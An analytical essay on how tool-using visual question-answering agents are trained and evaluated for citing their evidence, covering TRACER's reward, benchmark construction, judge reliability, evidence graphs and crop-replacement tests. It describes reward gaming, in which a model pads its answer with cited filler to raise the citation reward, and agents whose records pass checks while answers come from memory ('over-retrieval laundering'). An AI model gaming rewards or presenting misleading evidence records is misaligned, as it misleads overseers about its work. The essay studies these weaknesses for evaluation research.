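In the published motorcycle example described below, the only search has the identifier GoogleSearch_3, so TRACER evidently numbers calls by position. Yet the judge passed most of its records. Perhaps software converted the identifiers first, the judge did not apply the rule, or the experiments used different instructions. Anyone trying to reproduce the scores needs to know which of these happened. The simplest remedy is for the software that runs the tools to give every call a unique identifier and show it to both models.

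### The reward

TRACER first learns by imitation from the example records and then by reinforcement learning. The reward for a run is:

R_total = R_vqa × R_trace × (1 + 0.5 × R_cite)

R_vqa is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. R_trace is 1 if every entry in the record passes the checks and 0 if any entry fails. R_cite is the share of the run's tool calls that valid entries cite. Here are four versions of the bridge run, all with the right answer:

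| Run | R_trace | R_cite | R_total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four calls, with the description uncited | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| Three calls, without the description | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Four calls, with one fabricated citation | 0 | Any value | 0 |
| Four calls, with an added sentence that cites the description | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Dropping the unused description raises the reward from 1.375 to 1.5, as intended. But the last row shows that the model can get the same increase by keeping the description and adding "The photo shows a stone bridge with a plaque" to its answer, with a valid citation. This padding works because R_cite measures the share of calls that the answer cites.

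A single bad entry removes the whole reward, even if the answer is right and the other entries are sound. This discourages fabricated citations but also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of good entries, independently of one another, a correct answer with three good entries would lose its reward about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). People agreed only moderately on relations, which suggests that some rejections would involve labels that people also dispute.

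During training, Yu and colleagues compare eight runs per question. They also use the records to adjust the credit for individual tool calls, so that useful calls can receive more credit than unused ones in the same run.

### How TRACE-BENCH was made

TRACE-BENCH, the set of examples for training and testing TRACER, reuses the pictures, questions and tool chains of ToolVQA. Yu and colleagues started with 23,655 candidates and kept 14,183, as follows:

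1. A model received the chain of calls and results, the written reasoning for each step, the question and the correct answer. It wrote a full answer, split it into sentences and attached a record to each one.
2. A first filter removed examples whose new answer contradicted the reference or whose record had a faulty format.
3. A second filter removed a cited piece of evidence from the run, left everything else in place, and tested whether the answer and its record still held up. If nothing changed, the citation failed.
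4. A judge model removed examples with false citations or unsuitable relations.

The example records are explanations written after the fact, because the writer already had the correct answer. TRACER writes its answers and records together, but it learned to do so from examples in which the answer came first.

Of the kept examples, 10,470 are for training, 1,163 for validation and 2,550 for testing. The test count matches the number of human-annotated test questions from Yin and colleagues, whose other 21,105 examples were machine-made. So the filters apparently removed 9,472 of the machine-made examples, about 45%, and none of the human-annotated ones. Human annotation may have made the test questions cleaner, but it is odd that none were removed. Yu and colleagues may have applied the filters only to the training data.

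### What the removal filter keeps

The second filter can reject good citations when the same fact appears twice. Suppose the search result in the bridge run also mentions that Venn's bridge opened in 1839. If the filter removes the plaque's date, the model can still calculate 38 from the search result, so the citation of the plaque fails the filter even though it is good evidence. An agent that checks a date against a second source creates this kind of duplicate. Yu and colleagues recognise that the removed fact may survive in another result or in the model's memory, and describe the filter as a cautious signal.

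Duplicates are common. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the questions in one test sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the places that annotators had marked. A sentence might repeat a figure from a chart, for example. The researchers then masked the evidence for questions that models had answered correctly with such a copy in the input. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of these answers stayed correct when only the marked evidence was masked but became wrong when all copies were masked, so removing one copy didn't reveal that the answers depended on the fact. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend masking all copies together, and warn that benchmarks built by masking single passages will contain too few questions of this kind.

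The filter also leaves out half of a fuller test. *SelfCite* (2025), a method for training models to cite text, measures both whether the cited text is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Let C be everything in the model's input, E the cited part, and L(X) a measure of how probable the model finds its sentence given the input X. The two scores are:

- necessity = L(C) − L(C without E)
- sufficiency = L(E) − L(C)

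Adding them cancels L(C) and leaves L(E) − L(C without E). With a good citation, the sentence is probable given the cited text alone and improbable when that text is removed from the context.

TRACE-BENCH's filter tests only whether a citation is necessary. Suppose the sentence about Venn's age cites only "born 2 March 1801". Removing the birth date changes the answer, so the citation passes. It would fail a sufficiency test because the opening date is missing.

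### TRACER's results

The main results cover the 2,550 test questions. Traceability is the share of answers whose entire record passes the judge's checks. Provenance F1 compares a record with the reference record. Neither metric applies to models that don't write records.

| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls | Traceability | Provenance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with tools | 54.43% | | | |
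| Qwen3-VL-8B, with tools, untrained | 26.62% | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on tool use | 70.94% | 4,949 | | |
| TRACER, imitation only | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% | 70.70% |
| TRACER, with reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% | 90.52% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise TRACER's lead of 23.8 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model they tested with tools. This lead is weak evidence about provenance because TRACER trained on more than 10,000 examples of the same kind, with the same tools, whereas Gemini only received the tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also several generations behind Gemini 4.

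A fairer comparison is with the same Qwen model trained on tool use alone. That training raised Qwen's score by 44.32 points to 70.94%, leaving TRACER 7.29 points ahead, or about 186 questions. This comparison still favours TRACER, because only TRACER also had reinforcement learning. When both models are trained by imitation alone, TRACER's advantage shrinks to 2.62 points, or about 67 questions.

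TRACER averaged 1.37 tool calls per question, 29.56% fewer than the 1.94 averaged by the model trained on tool use. More than half of this drop came from imitation, before the reward for citing a larger share of calls had any effect. The ready-made runs in TRACE-BENCH average 2.85 calls.

Getting the right evidence seems to be harder for TRACER than interpreting it. When Yu and colleagues gave it a finished run and asked only for the answer, it was right 95.72% of the time, compared with 78.23% when it had to choose the tool calls itself.

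### What each part of the reward does

Yu and colleagues also trained the model with one part of the reward missing:

| Reward | Correct answers | Tool calls | Traceability | Provenance precision | Provenance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% | 89.24% | 91.85% |
| Without R_cite | 75.13% | 4,251 | 87.28% | 74.20% | 85.12% |
| Without R_trace | 74.58% | 3,839 | 91.67% | 82.15% | 83.40% |

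R_cite is meant to discourage calls that support nothing. Without it, the model made 22% more calls and more of its citations were wrong.

In the table, traceability fell by more than six points without R_cite but only about two without R_trace, although the paper describes R_trace as the part that mainly keeps the records faithful. R_cite probably has the larger effect because it counts only citations in valid entries, so it rewards valid records too. R_trace made slightly more difference than R_cite to the number of correct answers.

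The ablations don't include a version rewarded only for correct answers, so they don't show how much of TRACER's 4.67-point gain from reinforcement learning comes from rewarding provenance. Both reduced versions still had a reward based on the records, and both beat imitation alone, by 1.57 points without R_cite and 1.02 points without R_trace.

### The motorcycle question

In one published example of these records, the question is when one of the motorcycle manufacturers in a picture first entered racing. Without tools, the model gave the wrong year. The model trained on tool use located an object, described a region, read text and searched the web, but several of its early calls returned nothing useful.

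After imitation training, TRACER described the image, ran OCR and searched, and its answer was correct. The record cited the description for the manufacturer's identity and the search for the date, but no sentence cited OCR. After reinforcement learning, TRACER skipped OCR and reached the same answer in two calls. The reward formula gives a reward of about 1.33 for citing two of three calls and 1.5 for citing two of two.

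The uncited OCR call could still have helped the agent, as could the description in the bridge run. The later run is stronger evidence that the agent didn't need the OCR call, but the comparison covers only one question, and the two runs came from differently trained models.

### How far to trust the judge

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge for the traceability scores. Its judgments matter most for the relation check, which has no exact rule. In *GenProve*, a judge model's average scores for different systems had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings. That is good evidence that the model can rank systems, but it doesn't show that the model judges individual sentences correctly.

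Judge models agree with human annotators on most single claims, but not all. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judge models with two human annotators. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with the other on 80.4% to 90.2%. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so some of the disagreement comes from claims that are hard for anyone to judge.

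The choice of checker can change a score considerably. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five automatic checkers on the same set of scientific answers. The share of citations they found unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. They mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but not on which ones to flag. Much of the range came from differences in how strict the checkers were. In a test against human labels, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the citations that people considered supported. A small specialised model accepted 90% of them, but it also accepted 46% of the unsupported ones.

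TRACER's traceability of 93.61% therefore depends on this judge and these instructions. The rise from 77.53% is more informative, since the grading method stayed the same. But the reward uses the same kinds of check, so the model may partly have learned to pass them. Provenance F1 also rose by about 20 points, and it doesn't need a judge at test time. However, a model produced its reference records, and a judge helped filter the examples.

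### Valid records for wrong answers

A record can pass every check even when the answer is wrong. If traceability and accuracy both cover all the test questions, at least 15.38% of TRACER's answers (93.61 − 78.23), or about 392, had a valid record but were wrong. The checks compare a sentence with a tool result, so they can't detect a misread plaque or a search page about the wrong Venn. They also don't test whether the answer addresses the question.

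A valid record can't rule out that a correct, well-supported answer came from the model's memory. In text-only tests, *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that the larger models cited sources for claims from memory about as readily as for claims from the supplied passages, and that standard support checks could not distinguish the two.

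## Support that rests on several steps

In a record like TRACER's, the sentence "Venn was born on 2 March 1801" cites the search result, and the quotation is exact. But the search result helps to answer the question only if its R. Venn is the engineer named on the plaque, and the record has no entry for that. The full argument for the answer has five premises:

- **A.** The plaque names R. Venn as the bridge's engineer.
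- **B.** The bridge opened on 9 May 1839.
- **C.** A civil engineer named R. Venn was born on 2 March 1801.
- **D.** The R. Venn on the plaque and the R. Venn in the search result are the same person.
- **E.** Someone born on 2 March 1801 was 38 on 9 May 1839.

The OCR result (O2) supports A and B, and the search result (O3) supports C. The calculator result (O4) gives the subtraction behind E, and the only other step is noticing that March comes before May. No single result supports D, because O2 has no date of birth and O3 doesn't mention the bridge. Together they give some reason to believe D, since the name and profession match and 38 is a plausible age for a bridge engineer. But the name and profession would match just as well if the bridge's engineer were an uncle, also called R. Venn, who was born in January 1795 and would have been 44.

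### Two people with one name

A shared name makes an identity premise like D easy to overlook. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows that true statements about different people with the same name can combine into a false biography. The paper's 500 ambiguous names, picked at random from Wikipedia, have an average of 4.6 entries each. The average for all names is presumably lower, but Wikipedia also leaves out most minor engineers, so its entries undercount the people who share a name.

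Checking sentences one at a time adds to the problem, because "Venn was born on 2 March 1801" will pass against a page about any Venn born on that date. *Molecular Facts* (2024) proposes adding an identifying detail to each claim before checking it. The example would become "The R. Venn who engineered this bridge was born on 2 March 1801." O3 alone doesn't support that, so the check exposes the missing premise.

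People can reasonably disagree about such cases. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) lists a claim as ambiguous if it uses a person's full name when the document doesn't give it. More context often helps. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", which doesn't show who "he" is, so their checker reads the whole source passage or a summary instead of the sentence alone. In the Venn example, the full web page might list the bridges he built, but the agent may have seen only a summary of it.

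An agent can also check an identification during the run. The search agent in *Struct-Searcher* (2026) keeps a graph of goals, evidence and hypotheses. Its instructions include "It is the Eiffel Tower" as a sample hypothesis, which evidence can support or refute. If D were a hypothesis in such a graph, the agent would have a reason to search for Venn and the bridge together.

### The bridge run as an evidence graph

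An evidence graph is a map of an argument. Its nodes are sources (such as a photo or web page), tool results, intermediate conclusions and the claims in the answer. Each link between them has a type, such as "derived from", "supports" or "contradicts". The graph for the bridge run has these links:

- The OCR tool derived O2 from the photo, and O2 supports A and B.
- The search tool derived O3 from a web page, and O3 supports C.
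- The calculator computed O4, which supports E.
- A, B, C, D and E jointly support the claim that Venn was 38.

No link leads into D, and none leads out of the image description, O1.

Joint support is the main reason to use a graph. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. Two texts each mention one purchase, and a third describes the healthcare strategy. The three texts support the claim only when combined. A checker that tests each citation separately would wrongly reject the claim, and it could also approve the bridge record, in which every quotation is accurate but D is missing.

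### What the run did and what it justified

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on the records of AI agents. They separate several relations that are easy to confuse:

| Term | Meaning | Example from the bridge run |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The agent presents a result as support for a claim | The answer cites O1 for the opening date |
| Supported | A person or judge model finds that the result justifies the claim | O2 justifies the opening date |
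| Omitted | The result was available but supports no claim in the answer | O1 |
| Contradicted | Two pieces of content cannot both be true | A web page dates the opening to 1841, but O2 has 1839 |

Whether a result supports a claim doesn't depend on whether it is cited. O1 in the table counts as both cited and omitted because omission depends on whether a result supports anything. A contradiction doesn't show which item is wrong.

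Support is also not transitive in this scheme. O3 supports C, and C helps to support the final claim, but O3 alone does not support the final claim. An auditor therefore can't check only the first and last links of a chain and assume that the source supports the answer.

The survey also distinguishes the execution of a run from its justification. Software can log that the search query contained "R. Venn" and that the search returned O3. Even with more detailed logs, someone has to change O2 and rerun the step to find out whether O2 influenced the query, and has to read O3 and the claim to find out whether O3 supports it.

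A graph of the execution therefore doesn't show the missing premise. *Proof-of-Perception* (2026) represents a visual run as a graph whose nodes are tool calls and steps at which the model combines results, with links from each result to the steps that use it. The bridge run has no gap in such a graph, because the name passes from OCR to the search and the birth year passes from the search to the calculator. However, the search could still have found a different man with the same name.

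Support can also be incomplete when every step has its own fact. *MC-Search* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step searches, requires each sub-question to build on the previous answer and have its own supporting fact. The bridge run would meet both conditions, with O2 for the name and O3 for the date of birth, but D would still be missing.

### Coverage, soundness, contradictions and effort

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures for reports by research agents. They assume a graph that runs from sources through reasoning steps to claims.

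- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that have a complete path to sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a chosen threshold.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of the contradictions between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its graph and the cited sources.

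The formula for coverage is:

coverage = claims with a complete path / all claims

The longer version of the bridge answer makes three claims: what the plaque records, when Venn was born, and how old he was. Coverage is 3/3 if each claim only needs a path to a source. But the second and third claims are about the man on the plaque, so both depend on premise D, which has no support. If every necessary premise must be supported, coverage falls to 1/3. A web page that gives the birth date of the Venn who built this bridge would raise it back to 3/3.

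Rasheed and colleagues do not define "complete" precisely enough for the formula to determine which count is right. Anyone who reports coverage would need to state which rule they used and how finely they divided the answer into claims.

The paper proposes the four measures but reports no experiments with them. In a small illustration, coverage rises from 0.33 to 1 when a system records its reasoning steps, but no experts timed themselves checking real reports. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an automatic substitute for measuring audit effort. That count might be misleading, since five exact quotations can take less time to check than one vague inference.

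Other researchers have tested parts of the idea. Goo and colleagues compared citation checks that are close to soundness, and the checks often disagreed about which citations to flag. Metropolitansky and Larson tested a method that checks a claim against the texts the model used to write it, then against the texts behind those, and so on back to the sources. If the claim has support at one stage but not further back, the error probably entered between them. With the misread plaque, "The bridge opened in 1889" has support in O2 but not in the photo, so the error probably came from the OCR step.

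VeriTrail works only on text. Its tests covered 734 claims from book summaries and 560 from answers about news stories, and it detected unsupported claims better than the baseline methods did. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the whole chain. They define nine types of relation, and none of these benchmarks provides correct labels for more than one.

### Tracing scientific conclusions to figures

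*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether models can give the evidence for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. The benchmark has 235 tasks based on 170 papers in biology, chemistry, computer science and physics. In each task, the model receives a question with figures and tables from a paper and has to work out the scientific conclusion.

Each task has an argument graph with four kinds of node: visual sources such as figure panels, evidence statements describing what a reader can observe in them, background knowledge from the paper's references, and claims. A language model drafted the graphs. Experts then marked the image region behind each evidence statement, rewrote the statements in cautious language and checked the links between nodes. Two experts reviewed each of the 260 candidate tasks, and 25 were removed after review.

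The tasks average 9.9 "hops", but Li and colleagues count every link in the graph as a hop, and the chains themselves are much shorter. Only 110 of the 235 tasks have an intermediate claim between the evidence and the final conclusion, so the other 125 mainly require combining observations.

A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives each answer three scores. Accuracy measures whether the conclusion is right. Evidence coverage is the share of the graph's evidence statements that appear in the answer, and claim coverage is the same measure for the graph's intermediate claims. For example, an answer that includes three of five evidence statements gets 60% for evidence coverage, even if its conclusion is wrong.

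These scores assess the nodes of the graph but not its links. An answer could list all the evidence without explaining how it leads to the conclusion and still get 100% for evidence coverage. Irrelevant additions don't lower the score either, so the scoring may favour long answers.

The table gives averages for eight models.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Evidence coverage | Claim coverage |
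|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 38.7% | 26.5% | 26.8% |
| Figures and tables | 46.1% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| The same, with a cropping tool | 50.6% | 57.0% | 45.3% |
| Figures and tables, with the experts' evidence statements | 73.5% | – | 63.5% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 67.7% from figures and tables alone and 69.8% with the cropping tool. The test did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

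With captions alone, accuracy was 38.7%, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model read the figures. When the models did have the figures, answers that included less than 20% of the evidence were correct 25.1% of the time, and answers that included at least 80% were correct only 62.6% of the time. One model, Intern-S2, became more accurate with the cropping tool (from 26.8% to 34.0%), but its evidence coverage fell from 41.8% to 32.6%.

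Among runs that used the cropping tool, 62.1% hit at least one region marked as evidence, but only 12.7% hit all of them. A crop counted as a hit only if its overlap with a marked region was at least half of the total area the two covered together, so a looser crop could have contained the evidence and still counted as a miss.

Li and colleagues attribute 57.2% of the 1,014 wrong answers to problems with obtaining evidence and 31.8% to problems with reasoning. The 57.2% includes 14.0 points from cases in which the model still failed when given the experts' statements, leaving some of them out of its answer. These cases look more like failures to use evidence. Counting them as reasoning problems gives 43.2% for obtaining evidence and 45.8% for reasoning, so the two problems may be about equally common. Even with the experts' statements, the best model reached only 69.1% on the hardest tasks.

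The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with the human consensus on 92% of the accuracy labels and 85% of the evidence statements across 384 answers. A more serious problem, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that each graph is only one plausible reconstruction of a paper's argument. A model therefore loses coverage if it reaches the conclusion through other valid evidence.

### A complete graph with weak links

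Suppose the bridge agent finds a page that connects Venn with the bridge, so D is supported too. The graph is now complete, but the answer may still be doubtful. If the five premises are independent and each is 85% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Coverage would be 1, and so would soundness if a checker scored every citation at 0.85, because that is above the 0.5 threshold in Rasheed and colleagues' illustration.

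King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, use this multiplication to estimate whether an agent has succeeded. A model splits "the agent accomplished its task" into smaller claims and attaches evidence from the run, labelled as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. It then estimates each claim's probability, and the product of these probabilities is the overall confidence.

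On three sets of agent tasks, including software repair, these estimates matched the actual success rates better than a model's directly stated confidence did. King and colleagues found that the improvement came from scoring the claims separately and combining the scores, not from building the graph alone. None of the three sets tests agents on questions about pictures.

As with the chain of four steps at 90% each, multiplying the model's confidence in each premise can give a very inaccurate result if the premises are not independent. The result also depends on how the auditor divides the argument. Splitting one premise into two lowers the product unless the model's confidence in each part is enough higher to compensate.

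A complete graph can also be one-sided. If the agent stops after one page about Venn, its sources contain no contradictions and contradiction transparency is 0/0, even though a second search might have found the uncle.

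## Testing whether the answer depended on a tool result

An evidence graph can show that the results in the bridge run support the answer 38, but not whether the model relied on them, that is, whether different results would have changed its answer or its confidence in that answer.

*Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) describes "over-retrieval laundering", in which an agent makes several redundant searches, gets results that don't support its answer, and answers from what the model learned in training. The run's record is enough to check the searches and the missing support, but not where the answer came from, because that depends on what the model would have done with different results.

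Testing whether an answer depended on a tool result requires changing that result and comparing the outcomes. For example, an auditor could change the opening year in the OCR result from 1839 to 1849 and let the run continue. An answer that relies on the year should change from 38 to 48. One rerun may not be enough, because many models give varying answers to the same input. If the answer changes in 10% of reruns with the original text and 60% with the altered text, the alteration accounts for the additional 50 percentage points.

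### Three routes to an answer

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, from August 2026, contains the most thorough interventions on visual tools so far. Wang and colleagues separate three ways that a model's answer can be affected: directly by the question and original image, by what the returned crop shows, and by the act of calling the tool itself. A model's accuracy with tools combines all three effects, but an answer relies on the tool result only if what the crop shows affects it.

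The study tested six open models. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL have a crop-and-zoom tool, while Thyme crops images by writing Python code. The five benchmarks (V\*, two versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite) have between 191 and 1,919 questions each, mostly about small details in large pictures.

### Tools off, then every crop replaced

The first test compared each model with and without tools. With tools, Mini-o3 gained between 4.8 and 21.3 points, depending on the benchmark, but DeepEyes never gained and lost up to 1.4 points. Even a large gain could come from the act of calling a tool rather than from the result it returned.

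In the second test, the models kept their tools, but software replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. The model received the wrong crops during the run, so it could react to them. These are the results on V\*:

| Model | Accuracy without tools | With real crops | With random crops | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops | Random-crop runs that hit the 12-call limit |
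|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 | 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 | 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes averaged about one crop per question and was just as accurate when those crops were replaced with random ones. Thyme's accuracy also barely changed, but that means much less because Thyme made only one call for every ten questions. Pixel Reasoner lost only 2.1 points on V\* but 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, so a model's reliance on crops can vary with the questions.

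Much of Mini-o3's fall from 87.8% to 23.6% comes from a sensible reaction to a faulty tool, so the fall overstates how strongly the model relies on tool results. When asked what a glove was made of, Mini-o3 wrote that the crop had missed the glove and requested another. Since every crop was random, a model that behaves this way keeps trying until it runs out of calls. A run without an answer counts as wrong, so a score based on accuracy penalises a model for detecting the fault. When DeepEyes received random coloured noise for the same question, it wrote that the glove matched the appearance of rubber and answered without mentioning the noise.

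Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a rule that forced the model to answer when it reached the limit. Accuracy rose to 36.6% for Mini-o3, 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models still scored far below their accuracy with real crops. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had lost useful visual evidence.

That can explain only part of the remaining drop. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 84.2% with no crops, so losing the information in them should lower its score by about 7 points, but the score fell by 18. The other 11 points presumably come from random crops that misled the model, or from a long history of failed calls. For Mini-o3, losing the crops' information explains only about 5 of the 51 points. The large drops show that these models respond to what the tool returns, but they are larger than the benefit of the real crops.

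The size of the drop also depends on the replacement image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black images, about twice its score with random crops. In the glove example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photo. Mini-o3 did even worse with black images, at 13.6%.

### Visual Evidence Gain

The third test replaces a single crop and keeps everything before it the same. Instead of letting the run continue, software adds the marker that normally comes before an answer and reads the probability the model gives to each multiple-choice option. The confidence gap is:

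g = P(correct option) − P(most probable wrong option)

The gap runs from −1 to 1. Software measures it before the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the rise with the real crop minus the rise with the random one:

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

In practice, each value is an average over three random crops.

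Suppose the bridge question asks for the opening year and has four options. Before any crop, the model gives the correct answer, 1839, a probability of 45% and the most probable wrong option, 1889, 25%, a gap of 0.20. With a crop of the plaque, the probabilities are 88% and 8%, a gap of 0.80. With a random crop that shows other stonework, they are 65% and 15%, a gap of 0.50. The plaque crop raises the gap by 0.60 and the random crop raises it by 0.30, so VEG is the difference, 0.30. The random crop therefore produces half the rise that the plaque crop does.

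Wang and colleagues report this measure for three models on V\*. The figures are changes in the confidence gap, not in accuracy.

| Model | Average rise, real crop | Average rise, random crop | Average VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | Calls with VEG beyond 0.1 in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 13% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 34% |
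| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 29% |

For DeepEyes, a random crop produced 87% of the rise that a real crop did. The paper attributes this to the act of calling a tool. The timing of the first measurement might explain some of the rise, because the software interrupts the model just as it is about to use a tool, when it may be less ready to answer. The timing wouldn't distort VEG, which compares two measurements taken after the same call.

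The paper calls DeepEyes "structurally inactive", which is a little too strong. About one crop in eight changed the model's confidence gap by more than 0.1, and VEG averaged 0.10 when the model was not already very confident.

Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when its gap was already above 0.95, a state the paper calls saturated. The crops from those calls had almost no effect because the gap had little room to rise. In the remaining calls, VEG averaged 0.55. Mini-o3's average VEG fell from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 from the fourth call onwards.

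A negative VEG means the real crop left the model further from the correct answer than a random crop did. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered incorrectly, VEG averaged −0.20, so the model was using the crops, but using them made its answers worse.

VEG measures only movement towards the correct option, so it can miss cases where the answer relied on a tool result. If a crop switches the model's answer from 1849 to 1889 and both years are wrong, the answer relied on the crop, but VEG could be near zero. VEG also requires a known correct answer. Without one, an auditor could instead measure the gap between the model's chosen option and the next most probable option.

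VisualProbe's questions have no fixed options, so the researchers instead measured the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer. The three models differed in broadly the same ways as on V\*, but the scores varied so widely that the researchers didn't apply their thresholds to them.

### Four groups of runs

Wang and colleagues then sort runs into four groups by fixed rules:

- **No call.** The model never used the tool.
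- **Calling without looking.** The gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning.** At least one crop helped, but the model kept calling after its gap had passed 0.95, or it hit the call limit.
- **Calibrated.** All other runs.

A group's contribution to the accuracy gain is its share of the runs multiplied by its average gain over answers without tools. Calibrated runs made up 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs on V\* and gained 36.2 points on average, so they contributed 7.6 points. Each cell below gives the share of runs, then the contribution in points.

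| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4%; 0.0 | 72.8%; −0.5 | 0.0%; 0.0 | 7.9%; +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1%; −0.2 | 58.6%; +2.0 | 4.2%; −0.9 | 24.1%; +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2%; −0.5 | 70.7%; −0.2 | 3.1%; −0.1 | 20.9%; +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5%; −0.3 | 34.6%; +1.9 | 9.9%; +0.6 | 45.0%; +3.3 | +5.5 |

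Calibrated runs account for 60% of Mini-o3's gain, 80% of Qwen3-VL-4B's and 110% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, the last exceeding 100% because that model's other groups lost accuracy overall. On HR-Bench-4K, calibrated runs contributed 3.4 of Mini-o3's 4.8 points and 4.4 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.0. The "illusion" in the title is that a rise in average accuracy makes tool use look effective in general, although most of the rise comes from a minority of runs. The researchers suspect that training on final answers alone causes this, but they haven't tested it.

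This result is less surprising given how the groups are defined, because both the confidence gap and VEG depend on the correct answer. A model that is already confident in the correct option has little accuracy left to gain, and a model that a crop has moved towards the correct option is more likely to end up right. The definitions themselves therefore put many of the gains in the calibrated group.

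Mini-o3's gains are hardly concentrated, since 45% of its runs produced 60% of the gain. Its calibrated runs gained 7.3 points on average, not much more than the 5.5 and 5.9 points in the two groups with supposedly faulty tool use. V\* also has only 191 questions, so the 0.5 points contributed by DeepEyes' calibrated runs amount to a single question.

The label "calling without looking" doesn't fit every run in its group. If a model's only crop moves it from the right answer to a wrong one, VEG is negative and therefore below 0.01, so the run is put in this group even though its answer depended on the crop. The model's text still gives the label some independent support. In about 58% of these runs, the model had already written its final answer before the first call, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

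Varying the VEG threshold from 0.005 to 0.05 hardly changed the calibrated group's contribution for the three models that gained from tools. Varying the saturation threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 kept that contribution between 7.4 and 7.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The exception was Mini-o3 at 0.80, where calibrated runs contributed only 2.0 of the 5.5 points.

### When the photo contains the same evidence

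A crop contains nothing that isn't in the full-size photo. If the detail is already legible in the model's copy of the photo, replacing the crop with a random one removes no information needed for the answer. An unchanged answer can therefore mean either that the model ignores crops or that this crop wasn't needed.

An earlier experiment has the same problem. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the crops in finished runs on V\* with crops of the wrong area. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel Reasoner. When they left the crops alone and inserted small mistakes into the models' written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points, respectively.

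The replay tests changed the crops in old runs but kept the original reasoning, which may already have described what the real crops showed. Wang and colleagues raise this objection, so they replaced crops while the model was still working. Results for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner barely changed in that test either, so descriptions in the original reasoning are not the whole explanation.

A better way to separate the two explanations is to ask questions that the model can't answer from its first view of the picture. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 such questions about crowded street scenes, bookshelves, maps and documents. In 99% of them, the key detail takes up no more than 1% of the picture. None of the nine models they tested scored above 20% without a crop tool. The researchers then let the models request crops but replaced every crop with a black image of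 the same size.

| Model | V\*, real crops | V\*, black crops | VisualNeedle, no tools | VisualNeedle, real crops | VisualNeedle, black crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 84.3% | 16.3% | 56.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 75.9% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 85.3% | 8.3% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

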